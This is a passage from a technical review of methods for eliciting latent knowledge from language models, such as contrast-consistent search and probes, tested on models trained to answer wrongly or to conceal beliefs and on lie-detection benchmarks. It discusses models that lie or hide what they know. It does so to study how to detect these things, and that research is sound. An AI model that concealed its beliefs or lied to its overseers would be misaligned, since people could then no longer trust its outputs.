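All seven probes recovered answers that the model's output did not give, even on questions harder than any in their training data. The best supervised probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, and 54% of the gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71. Logistic regression on contrast pairs uses the same activations as CCS, so the 21-point difference between them on Bob's hard questions is roughly the performance lost by training without labels.

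The last column is the most important for unsupervised elicitation. An unsupervised method is supposed to learn from any questions, including those nobody can check. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on everything, its share of the gap fell from 54% to 15% (an AUROC of about 0.58). Reaching 54% requires someone to pick out easy questions that the model answers truthfully. Anyone who could do that could probably label those questions too, and would then do better with a supervised probe. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the two methods do not benefit directly from being unsupervised.

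It is unclear why the extra data hurts. The hard questions are probably not the main cause, because CCS still recovered 66% of the gap on Bob's questions after training on Alice's questions of every difficulty. Adding Bob's prompts may matter more. In Alice's prompts, the true answer and the answer the named person would give are the same. Once Bob's prompts are included, these two answers differ, and both satisfy the CCS losses. Training on Alice's and Bob's easy questions together would help separate the two explanations.

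Supervised probes usually tracked the truth in the middle layers, but in later layers they sometimes switched to tracking the model's output, much as CCS did in UnifiedQA's decoder. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that performed nearly as well as the best one on the training questions. CCS and the principal component rarely made this switch at any layer. Their accuracy on trusted questions was a good guide to their accuracy on Bob's, but it was already low on the trusted ones.

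The averages hide large differences between datasets. Trained on Alice's easy questions, CCS recovered 93% of the gap for review sentiment and 28% for science questions. On a dataset about regional capitals, it recovered −668%. The gap there is small, with a floor of 0.89 and a ceiling of 0.93, so an AUROC of very roughly 0.6 produces this large negative percentage. With Mistral 7B, one of the base models, CCS was also sensitive to prompt wording. Replacing the single prompt template with a varied mixture cut its recovery from 67% to −1%, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

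A less ambitious goal is to detect that an output is unreliable without recovering the right answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded each probe's outputs at all layers on Alice's easy questions and measured how far a new question's outputs fell from that pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.90 for CCS and up to 0.95 for supervised probes. A detector could do this just by picking up the name Bob, which appears in all of his prompts. But this one seems to respond at least partly to the change in the model's behavior, because the scores were clearly lower on three datasets where its answers for Bob and Alice differed little.

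### Trained-in errors and natural ones

A model trained to give a wrong answer may interpret the question in a way that makes the answer right. Four of the 12 datasets use the form "Does Bob think that Sydney is in the Northern hemisphere?" The model learns to answer yes, which is the right answer to the question as worded, given how Bob behaves in the training data. Smith and colleagues raise the more general problem that training a model to answer wrongly after a trigger might teach it that the trigger changes which answer is right. The other eight datasets only attach Bob's name to the question, which makes it less natural to read the question as asking what Bob thinks but does not rule out that reading.

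Fine-tuning may also make the truth easier to find, because it teaches the model Alice's correct answers as well as Bob's errors on the same kind of question. A model that picked up a misconception from its pretraining data has not been trained this way. Mallen and colleagues add that the activations only had to represent two characters. They think it implausible that a model could keep a separate record of what every person would say available in most contexts.

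Natural errors also lack a marker like Bob's name, which the evaluator can use to identify outputs to distrust. A model might instead use one unreliable procedure throughout that gives correct answers wherever people can check. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not focus on this case. Their results are good evidence that a model can represent an answer it does not give, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens without special training.

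*Inside-Out* (2025) compares the factual knowledge that models encode with what their outputs express, and finds that they consistently encode more than they express, by varying amounts. In an extreme case, a model knows an answer perfectly but is very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated attempts. Questions like this would suit a test of unsupervised methods, because nobody has prompted or trained the model to get them wrong. Finding them takes labels, but the evaluator would use the labels only to choose and score the questions.

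ICM's benchmark results are a loose version of such a test. Its gain over zero-shot prompting on GSM8K means that the fine-tuned model was right on more than half of the solutions that the original misjudged. But even examples with random labels corrected some of those mistakes, so those mistakes were shallow. ICM might also do badly on errors that were trained into the model. If every prompt contained Bob's name, Bob's rule would make the labels easy to predict from one another, and ICM would probably choose labels that follow it.

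### Lie-detection benchmarks

A lie is a wrong output that the model knows to be wrong, so benchmarks for lie detectors could also test unsupervised elicitation, but so far they provide little evidence about it. The trained detectors that Cooney and colleagues evaluated all learn from labeled examples of lying and honesty. They cite an earlier benchmark, Liars' Bench, on which two types of trained detector performed close to chance in many settings, but neither result shows how CCS would perform.

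The experiments show that a probe's measured performance can depend heavily on its cut-off, so an evaluator should report AUROC alongside accuracy and explain how the cut-off was chosen. On models trained to conceal something, one probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, little better than guessing. Its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest answers, and much of the loss in accuracy came from a badly placed cut-off. In another case, Cooney and colleagues reproduced a published probe's detection rate of 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in how its cut-off was set. Correcting the mistake lowered the rate to 73.2%.

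They also checked whether training caused the drop. They prompted models without the special training to show one of the concealed behaviors, hiding a belief about the user's gender. Two detectors did badly even then, so they could not handle this kind of lie in the first place. A third, a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the training is the more likely cause of its drop. A test of CCS on models trained to lie would need the same comparison.

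The evidence that a test model holds its hidden belief also varies in strength. Cooney and colleagues tried gender-concealing models on new tasks where the user's gender matters but nobody asks about it. An earlier model, trained to treat the user as female, assumed a male user 23% of the time. Their own models acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with a newer one. A consistent model could still score below 100%, because the tasks allow answers that don't depend on gender. Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of publicly available test models and, for most of them, found limited evidence that the model believes the opposite of what it says. As *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues, success on a test model whose knowledge is easy to elicit, or failure on one that has lost the knowledge, is weak evidence of how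 well a method works.

### A method that starts from the answer

*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares CCS with a method that uses the correct answer to each question, so the comparison is unfair. The paper reports an average accuracy of 84.7% for its method, against 78.5% for CCS, on benchmarks that include quirky models. It also reports that the method identifies latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the output is wrong or evasive.

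The method breaks a model's activations into many separate features and looks for those that carry the knowledge. It first compares the features that are active when the prompt ends with the correct answer with those that are active for the wrong answers. It then chooses the layer where inserting activations from the correct-answer prompt most increases the probability of that answer. It keeps only the features that raise this probability, adds them to the model's activations and reads off the new output. Because each stage selects whatever pushes the model toward the answer given to the procedure, the method could make a model produce a correct answer that it never knew.

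There are other reasons to be cautious about the paper by Park and colleagues. The six accuracies in its main results table average 83.4% for the new method and 74.0% for CCS. These differ from the averages given in the text. The paper also credits CCS to Mallen and colleagues, who tested it but did not invent it. It describes the quirky data as 1,200 factual questions, although the original datasets also include arithmetic and the sentiment of product reviews.

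The researchers could test how much the supplied answer matters by giving the method a randomly chosen wrong answer instead of the correct one and keeping everything else the same. If the model then produced that wrong answer about as often as it now produces the right one, the method would be steering the model, and the method's accuracy would not be evidence of what the model knew.

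## Testing whether the method has found something other than truth

A method that corrects the model's wrong answers is doing more than copying its output, but its labels may still follow something other than truth. Questions have many yes-or-no properties, and some of them correlate with the right answers on an ordinary benchmark. An evaluator can pick one such property, such as a character's opinion or the political slant of a statement, make sure it is unrelated to the right answers in the test data, and check whether the method's labels follow that property or the right answers. The evaluator needs this test for the knowledge, reach and concealment claims, but needs it for the accuracy claim only if someone plans to use the method on data other than the benchmark.

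### A perfect loss for any feature

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS losses cannot tell truth from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let h be a rule that gives each question a 1 or a 0, for example 1 if the question contains a number. Now take a probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h, and substitute these into the two losses:

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

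confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The second line holds because h is always 0 or 1, so either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss. Its final answer is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, which indicates only whether the question contains a number.

| Question | Right answer | h | p(yes) | p(no) | Total loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
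| Are cats reptiles? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is 22+59=81? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is 22+59=237? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The probe gets two of the four questions right, and reversing its sign would still give two.

A second theorem covers probes with imperfect losses, the kind that training produces in practice. We can make any probe give any set of answers we choose without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the one we want, we replace both of its probabilities with one minus their value. For example, p(yes) = 0.9 and p(no) = 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases.

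The proof needs a small correction to the confidence loss, which originally rewards probabilities near 0 but not probabilities near 1. In both the proof and their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues use the square of the smallest of p(yes), p(no), 1 − p(yes) and 1 − p(no). The corrected loss is also 0.01 before and after the change.

Both theorems show only that such probes exist. CCS uses a linear probe, which may be unable to produce the required outputs, and training may never arrive at them. But on a small dataset, with fewer training texts than activations per text, a linear probe can usually reproduce any labeling of those texts, even a random one. It can predict a feature on new questions only if the activations carry that feature in a form that a linear probe can use. The danger is therefore that the probe finds some other feature the model represents, and the losses are no reason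 to expect it to find truth instead.

### Why training favors salient features

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, studied which features CCS prefers by removing one loss at a time. They used Llama 2 7B and five datasets on which CCS is 87–100% accurate. Accuracy was still 81–100% with only the confidence loss, which pushes the probe toward confident answers, but fell to 60–70% with only the consistency loss, which pushes it to give a statement and its negation opposite values. On these datasets, the consistency loss therefore contributed less to accuracy than the confidence loss.

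Their explanation is that the confidence loss pulls the probe toward directions along which the activations vary a lot. If the length of θ is fixed, a probe can give outputs near 0 or 1 only when the activations lie far from zero along its direction. On movie reviews, probes trained with this loss alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a perpendicular one. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0.

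The consistency loss helps in some cases. Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after the answer. On statements about cities, the top principal component of the contrast-pair differences was 51% accurate and the second was 97% accurate, so something other than truth varied most. CCS still had a median accuracy of 98%. This advantage tends not to show up in comparisons at the answer word.

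One might expect the same loss to rule out a word that appears in both halves of a pair. If both halves end with "Banana", a probe that detects the word outputs 1 twice, and its consistency loss is 1. But Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how such a word can still mislead the probe. A model may represent two features and also, along a separate direction, whether exactly one of them is present. Suppose that a random half of the review prompts end with "Banana" and the rest with "Shed", and that some direction has these values:

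| Added word | Half labeled "positive" | Half labeled "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 |

The values flip within each pair, as the losses require. The "positive" halves average 0, and so do the "negative" halves, so centering removes nothing. A probe along this direction has a low loss and sorts the prompts by their last word.

Truth also depends on a combination of the label and a property of the question. For example, the text "the sentiment is positive" is true if the label matches the review. CCS therefore could not reject every combination of this kind without also rejecting truth.

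### Planted words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues planted rival features in prompts to test whether unsupervised methods would find them. They used three models: Chinchilla (70 billion parameters); T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also tested; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with the top principal component and with k-means clustering, which split the contrast-pair differences into two groups. They ran each method with 50 random seeds, with and without the planted feature, and scored its labels against both the right answers and the planted feature.

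| Planted feature | Chinchilla | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word after a movie review | Principal component and k-means follow the word; CCS does so on many seeds | Similar, with lower accuracy | More resistant, but CCS follows the word on some seeds |
| Alice's stated opinion | All three methods follow Alice after one mention | Same | They mostly follow Alice after several mentions; CCS varies by seed |
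| Alice's implied opinion | CCS follows Alice on almost half of the seeds; the others mostly give the right topic | No clear effect | No clear effect |

In the first experiment, a random half of the prompts ended with "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods fell to about 50% accuracy at classifying the sentiment of the reviews, while many CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. This is an extreme case, because the methods read the activations at the last token, which was the added word. Even so, when the task was to identify the topic of a text, the top principal component and k-means on Chinchilla still mostly found the right topic, and CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the word.

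The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave a review, and stated Alice's opinion of it, which was chosen at random to be positive or negative. It ended with the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion and predicted the review's sentiment poorly. On Chinchilla, this happened at every layer Farquhar and colleagues tried.

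The probes may have found a representation of Alice's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that a simpler feature fits the results equally well. The probes may only detect whether the two uses of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt match. An evaluator could separate these explanations by having Alice express an opinion without either word, for instance by saying that she would gladly watch the film again. The prompt also describes everyone as copying Alice, which makes her answer the most likely continuation, so a probe that tracked the model's own prediction would get the same scores.

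The third experiment comes closest to testing the worry about human belief. The prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company", and showed her sorting texts by topic, correctly except when the text was about a company. Half of the test texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues set each probe's sign using only the other half, so a probe that had learned Alice's habit would be wrong about companies and right about everything else. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla fit this pattern.

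This result is weaker than it looks. It appeared in only one of three models, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it in three others, where ordinary CCS had high accuracy. The wording of the test is also a problem. Each text ended with a report of which choice Alice "says", and because Alice habitually picks the wrong topic for companies, a report that she does so is true. A probe that followed Alice may therefore have judged the text correctly, much as a model trained on Bob's errors is right when it reports what Bob thinks.

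These failures count against a method only if the right answer can still be read from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues used logistic regression as a ceiling, but they report its accuracy on its training data, which can be high even if the probe has learned nothing general. Laurito and colleagues provide better evidence from another model, Mistral 7B, because they held out 30% of the data for testing. With random words added to the reviews, logistic regression reached 94% accuracy on sentiment, so the information was in the activations even though the unsupervised methods did not select it.

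### A rival that nobody planted

Schouten and Bloem found a naturally occurring rival to truth in COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. In one item, a man cuts into a long line, and the two options for the more likely result are "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". CCS had a median accuracy of 55% over 30 seeds, and its best run reached 68%.

To find out why, Schouten and Bloem used their rewritten version of CCS, which returns a list of directions instead of one. Each direction has an eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the two halves of the contrast pairs take opposite values along it. On a dataset of Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue was far larger than the rest, as expected if the pairs differ in only one respect. On COPA, two stood out. Schouten and Bloem read the items with the most extreme values along the top direction and saw that it separated unpleasant answers from pleasant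 ones. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy.

The sentiment feature was identified by inspection, so we don't know how well it accounts for the whole dataset. But the procedure is useful because most of it needs no labels. An evaluator can compute the eigenvalues, look at extreme examples along each leading direction, and check what they have in common. The evaluator needs labels only to confirm that the second direction, and not the first, follows the truth. Across the datasets, CCS was less reliable where the eigenvalues were more evenly spread.

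### Listing the candidates

If unsupervised search can return several features, perhaps an evaluator could collect them all and then pick out the model's own beliefs. Burns proposed this in 2022, a year before the DeepMind experiments, in the post about how CCS might fit into a larger plan for alignment. The proposal rests on four hypotheses:

1. A model consistently represents only a few truth-like features.
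2. A method like CCS can find them all, for example by searching for one feature and then for another that has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first.
3. One of them is what the model itself believes.
4. Further unsupervised tests can single it out.

Burns supports the first hypothesis by arguing that a model has limited use for most such features. Representing whether a statement is true and whether people would think so may help the model with an ordinary question, but representing whether Bill Gates would think so probably doesn't, unless the prompt mentions him. Burns usually imagines having to choose among two to eight candidates, which takes one to three bits of information, and thinks that even 1,024 candidates, or ten bits, might not be much harder.

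The proposed way to tell human belief from model belief is to use questions so hard that only the model can answer them. The human-belief feature should then give probabilities near 50%, because people don't know the answers, while the model's own belief should be confident either way. Burns also considers a harder case, in which one candidate is what a misaligned AI would say. An AI that lies on purpose has to keep track of when it is lying, so it should be easier to predict where the two candidates disagree from a lying AI's internal representations than from an honest one's.

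Farquhar and colleagues reject the first hypothesis. A model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, famous people and believers in various superstitions. Networks can represent very many features, and all these sets of beliefs would satisfy much the same consistency rules as the model's own knowledge. Adding more rules would exclude "Banana" and "Shed" but probably not another person's worldview.

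The two positions are closer than they seem, because Burns is counting the features a model computes on an ordinary question, while the DeepMind researchers are counting those that would be useful somewhere on the internet. A model could have thousands of the second kind but only a handful active in any one dataset. Schouten and Bloem's lists give this some support. Besides finding one direction on Amazon reviews and two on COPA, they examined statements that place a city in the right or wrong country, with and without "not". The first three directions corresponded to whether the statement was true, whether it would be true without any negation, and whether it contained a negation. The eigenvalues were much more spread out on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another.

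A model may have many truth-like features even if the list is short, because two features that give the same answer to every question in a dataset can't be told apart by their answers and may look like one direction. On easy questions, for example, human beliefs and the model's beliefs would give the same answers. Roger found more than 20 perpendicular probes with similar accuracy, which suggests that repeating the search can also make the list too long.

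The test with very hard questions has problems too. It would identify human belief only where people know that they don't know the answer. Where people are confidently wrong, the feature for human belief would be as confident as the feature for the model's own belief. And a feature like the presence of "Banana" gives a confident answer however hard the question is, so the test works only if every feature on the list is truth-like.

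### Removing rivals by clustering

Laurito and colleagues propose removing the competing feature before training the probe. They first average the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair. The final answer word and the truth of the text have opposite values in the two halves, so they should cancel, while an added word or an opinion appears in both halves and remains in the average. They then group the averages with a clustering algorithm that doesn't require the number of clusters in advance. Finally, they center and rescale the activations within each cluster, separately for the two kinds of half.

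In the toy example above, a perfect clustering would put all the banana prompts in one group. Within that group, every "positive" half has the value +1 along the misleading direction and every "negative" half has −1. Subtracting the mean of each set of halves leaves 0 for all of them. The same happens in the shed group, so the misleading signal is removed. The difference between true and false remains because each group contains both positive and negative reviews.

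The table shows results on movie reviews for Mistral 7B. The last column uses ordinary centering as the baseline and logistic regression as the ceiling. The ceiling was 94% with random words and 85% with Alice's opinion.

| Planted feature | Method | Ordinary centering | Cluster normalization | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 59% |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51% | 81% | 70% |
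| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 72% |
| Alice's stated opinion | Top principal component | 68% | 69% | 6% |

Clustering helped a great deal in three of the four cases. The distractions, particularly Alice's opinion, were weaker than in the DeepMind experiments. Most ordinary CCS probes were near chance on review sentiment, but Laurito and colleagues report that only a few of these followed Alice. The rest had evidently found neither feature, which their accuracy on sentiment alone would not have revealed.

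The remedy depends on the clusters following the rival and not the truth. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the average of a pair contains no information about the right answer. They say this seems to hold in practice, but it isn't guaranteed. After reading an entire review, a model may well represent the review's sentiment, which would be the same in both halves of the pair. If the clusters separated good reviews from bad ones, the normalization would erase what the probe was supposed to find.

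The method can also fail to find the rival feature. Canavan and colleagues tried it on math problems in which a professor endorses one of two solutions, and it did not appreciably improve either CCS or the top principal component. A likely reason is that every prompt mentions a different problem and a different number, so agreement with the professor doesn't form obvious clusters the way a repeated word does. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method also doesn't separate the model's own knowledge from that of a character the model simulates.

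### More realistic rivals and more methods

Canavan and colleagues made salient features the first of their three challenges for unsupervised elicitation. They tested a wider range of methods than the earlier experiments had, all on Llama 3.1 8B. The prompting methods were zero-shot, few-shot with random labels, and bootstrapping, with golden few-shot as a ceiling. The probes included random directions, CCS and the top principal component, with a supervised probe as a ceiling. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, using a probe trained on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

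In the main experiment, each prompt contained a GSM8K problem, two solutions of which one was correct, and the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. A cue favored one of the solutions at random. The cue was a remark that a professor had given that solution's answer, extra punctuation such as exclamation points, or a change of tense. For the other two datasets, Canavan and colleagues used features already present in the text. LIAR consists of political statements labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. Civil Comments consists of comments from news sites, labeled for toxicity, sexual explicitness and similar qualities.

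| Data | Requested feature | Rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Correct solution | Professor's answer | Most methods lost over 10 points |
| GSM8K | Correct solution | Punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| GSM8K | Correct solution | Tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| LIAR | Factual correctness | Political leaning | All but ensembles of principal components followed leaning more closely |
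| Civil Comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | All but bootstrapping followed toxicity about as closely or more closely |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's remark does more damage because it is more salient to the model. This is plausible, but they infer salience from the damage. They could test the explanation independently by measuring how much of the variation in the activations each cue accounts for.

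The professor's remark also differs from the other cues because what a professor says is normally evidence about the right answer, and nothing in the prompt indicates that this professor is picking at random. Extra exclamation points provide no such evidence. If the remark changed the model's belief, a method that followed the remark may have been reporting that belief accurately. An evaluator could compare the professor with an uninformative source, such as a random number generator.

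The results for LIAR and Civil Comments avoid this difficulty, because the rival isn't evidence for the requested feature. They also show, as planted cues can't, that most methods' labels followed political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's labels followed it. An unsupervised method can identify the requested feature only from the wording of the question, and here that was not enough for most methods. But factual correctness is also harder to judge than leaning, because it requires knowing the facts, while a statement's slant is usually visible in the text. Deciding how much of a failure to blame on the method therefore requires knowing how well the supervised ceiling performs on each label.

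A method can also find length instead of truth. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report low performance on separating safe computer commands from malicious ones, even with equal numbers of each. They attribute this partly to salient features such as answer length.

### What ensembling repaired

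Canavan and colleagues hoped that a combination of many probes would contain the right feature even if the most salient one was wrong. They summed the scores of 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading principal components, and tried two ways of weighting them.

The first way of combining the probes uses no labels. It adds them one at a time, reversing the sign of any probe that disagrees with the running total on more than half of the questions. If most of the probes respond to the same rival to truth, this will strengthen the combined response to that rival. The second way gives more weight to probes that do well on the labeled number comparisons. The weight is proportional to exp[(AUROC − 0.5)/0.1], so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on these easy questions gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance.

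Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that avoided political leaning on LIAR. On Civil Comments, only bootstrapping avoided toxicity. Training a single probe on the CCS losses and the easy labels together avoided neither political leaning nor toxicity. Rescaling the probes to stop high-variance directions from dominating an ensemble made the results worse on the problems with a professor. With so many methods and so few datasets, one success each for ensembling and bootstrapping could easily be luck, and a user without labels would not have known which of the two to trust.

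Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping, which takes less compute, as a stand-in for ICM, and they did not test any method that fine-tunes the model. ICM may well have the same weakness, since the model can apply the concept of political leaning throughout a dataset. The consistency check would not catch labels that always agree with the professor, because the professor favors exactly one solution to each problem and the labels therefore contain no contradictions. But ICM's search might behave differently from bootstrapping, and fine-tuning might change which feature stands out.

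### Running the test

The experiments suggest a procedure that works for any method that produces labels:

1. Choose a rival that could plausibly occur where people will use the method. Plant it in the prompts, or look for one that is already there.
2. Balance the data so that the rival is independent of the truth, with equal numbers of all four combinations.
3. Train supervised probes for both features and check on held-out questions that the model represents each of them.
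4. Run the method with and without the rival. If its sign is undetermined, fix the sign on questions where truth and the rival agree.
5. Score the labels against both features, and separately on the questions where the two disagree.

The last step matters because overall accuracy can be misleading. With balanced data, truth and the rival give the same answer on half of the questions. Let c be the method's accuracy on that half, and d its accuracy against the truth on the other half. Then

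accuracy on truth = ½(c + d)

accuracy on the rival = ½(c + 1 − d)

| What the labels follow | c | d | Accuracy on truth | Accuracy on the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The rival | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| An even mixture | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a method's accuracy on truth is 50%, it could have found the rival or nothing at all, and you need the second score to tell which. A method with 75% accuracy can look modestly successful even though it follows the rival in half of the cases where the rival conflicts with the truth.

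When a method fails, the evaluator can also find out whether its objective or its search caused the failure. For CCS, this means comparing the loss of a good truth probe with the loss of a good probe for the rival, on the same pairs. For ICM, it means computing U(D) once with the golden labels and once with labels that follow the rival, which would take much less compute than running the whole search. If the rival scores better, a more thorough search would only make the method worse. If the truth scores better, the objective was sound in this case and the search failed to find the truth.

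A pass shows that the method ignored one competing feature at one level of prominence. With T5-FLAN-XXL, the method ignored Alice's opinion when the prompt stated it once but not when the prompt repeated it several times, so one mild test is not enough. Ignoring punctuation is also weak evidence that a method will ignore a professor's opinion. Tests with several competing features, each at several strengths, would support a broader claim, but only about features that somebody has thought to test.

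The most important alternative to rule out, before claiming that a method elicits knowledge, is that it reports what people generally believe. This is also the hardest alternative to test. An evaluator can assign Alice's opinions at random but can't do the same with what people believe, which agrees with the reference answers on most questions. Balancing the data would require many questions that people get wrong but for which someone has the right answer. Planted opinions are an imperfect substitute, because a method could ignore Alice if the model treats her as one unreliable character, and still report what most people think.

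## Changing the prompt, the random seed and the training set

Planting a rival feature tests only for features that somebody has thought of. An evaluator can also look for errors without guessing the feature first, by changing something that doesn't affect the right answer and checking whether the method's answers change. If rewording a prompt turns a "yes" into a "no", one of the two answers must be wrong.

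This test works even on questions that nobody can check, because comparing two sets of answers takes no golden labels. When two runs of a method disagree on a yes-no question, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a share d of the questions, their average accuracy is therefore exactly 50% on those questions and at most 100% on the rest, which gives an overall maximum of

1 − d/2

Two runs that disagree on 30% of the questions can't have an average accuracy above 85%. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since two runs can give identical answers that are all wrong. For probes whose sign is undetermined, the evaluator has to fix the sign of each run in the same way before comparing runs. Otherwise two probes that differ only in sign would seem to disagree on every question.

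### Changes that should and should not matter

| Change | Should the answers change? |
|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning | No |
| A different random seed | No |
| A different sample or mix of training examples | No |
| A different layer | No, if the model has worked out the answer by then |
| Asking about a different property | Yes |

The last row is included because a method that gave the same answers whatever question was in the prompt would pass the other tests. Most of the methods Canavan and colleagues tried on political statements came close to doing this, since their labels followed political leaning even when the question was about factual correctness.

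To show that the method will work for other people, a paper has to test it with different prompts, seeds and training sets, because those people will write their own prompts. This test matters most for the claim that the method works on questions nobody can check, since users with such questions can't tell a good prompt or seed from a bad one. The test isn't necessary if the paper only claims accuracy with one fixed prompt and seed.

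A method that passes the test consistently finds something, but what it finds may not be knowledge. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give an example using probes trained with correct labels. They trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. But on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. They seemed to detect whether the city and the country belong together, which matches truth only when the sentence has no "not". An evaluator who compared these layers on negated statements would find very stable answers, almost all wrong. The probes from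 the middle layers classified both kinds of statement well.

### Spread in accuracy and agreement on answers

Burns and colleagues used between 8 and 13 prompts for each dataset. For each model and dataset, they computed the standard deviation of accuracy across the prompts, then averaged the standard deviations over the datasets. The table gives the means for the five models other than T0.

| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
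|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8% | 6.9 points |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2% | 6.1 points |
| Top principal component | 70.1% | 4.1 points |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 points |
| Supervised probe | 83.7% | 2.4 points |

CCS's accuracy varied about half as much as that of calibrated zero-shot prompting, and it varied less on each of the five models. On T0 it varied slightly more, by 3.3 points against 2.7. The lower variation is useful in practice, but the CCS losses may contribute little to it. Burns and colleagues trained a single probe on all of a dataset's prompts, so the training favored a direction that worked for all of them. They also centered the activations separately for each prompt, which removes any constant effect of the wording. Zero-shot prompting had neither advantage. The top principal component had both, and it achieved much of the same reduction in variation without using the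 losses. A harder test would train the probe on one prompt and try it on the others.

A method's answers can also change a lot between prompts when the spread in its accuracy is small. If a method answered 400 questions by flipping a coin, with new flips for each prompt, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of 2.5 points across prompts, compared with 3.2 for CCS. The coin-flipping method's answers under any two prompts would agree on only about half the questions.

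In a small example, three methods each answer the same ten questions with three different prompts. The first method gets questions 1 and 2 wrong with all three prompts. The second gets questions 1 and 2 wrong with the first prompt, 3 and 4 with the second, and 5 and 6 with the third. The third method gets question 1 wrong with the first prompt, 1 and 2 with the second, and 1, 2 and 3 with the third.

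| Method | Accuracy with each prompt | Standard deviation | Average agreement between two prompts | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors | 80%, 80%, 80% | 0 points | 100% | 80% |
| Different errors | 80%, 80%, 80% | 0 points | 60% | 100% |
| Growing errors | 90%, 80%, 70% | 8 points | 87% | 80% |

The first two methods have the same accuracy and no spread, but the second changes its answer to six of the ten questions. The third has the largest spread, yet its answers agree across prompts more often than the second's. The last column shows that disagreement can be useful, because the second method makes its errors on different questions with each prompt and a vote among the prompts corrects all of them. Voting can't correct the first method's errors, and a user without labels would have no sign of them.

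Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, compared probes by the angle between their directions and proposed that future work also measure how often the probes agree on test items. Agreement is more relevant to users, because two probes with very different directions can give the same answers.

The evaluator then has to decide how much agreement is impressive. Two sets of answers with accuracies a and b and unrelated errors would agree on a share

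ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

of the questions. At 71% accuracy, CCS's answers under two prompts would agree 59% of the time if the errors were unrelated, and could agree anywhere from 42% to 100% of the time depending on how the errors overlap. Farquhar and colleagues used this formula to compare CCS with the top principal component. The two methods agreed more often than unrelated errors would predict in every case, although only CCS uses the consistency of a statement and its negation. The same calculation would work for two prompts or two seeds.

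### Three prompts for TruthfulQA

Farquhar and colleagues also tested prompts that a researcher might naturally choose. Their default prompt for TruthfulQA gave a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The "literal" prompt first told the model to interpret each question literally and as being about the real world, to avoid common myths, and to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. The "professor" prompt presented the same text as instructions given to a Professor Smith. They took this wording from the original TruthfulQA paper, where it had improved models' answers, rather than designing it to confuse a probe.

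On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods were less accurate with the default prompt than with either of the others. The difference was largest for the top principal component and k-means clustering. On T5-11B, the methods mostly performed at chance with all three prompts. The differences on T5-FLAN-XXL were less systematic, although k-means did clearly better with the professor prompt.

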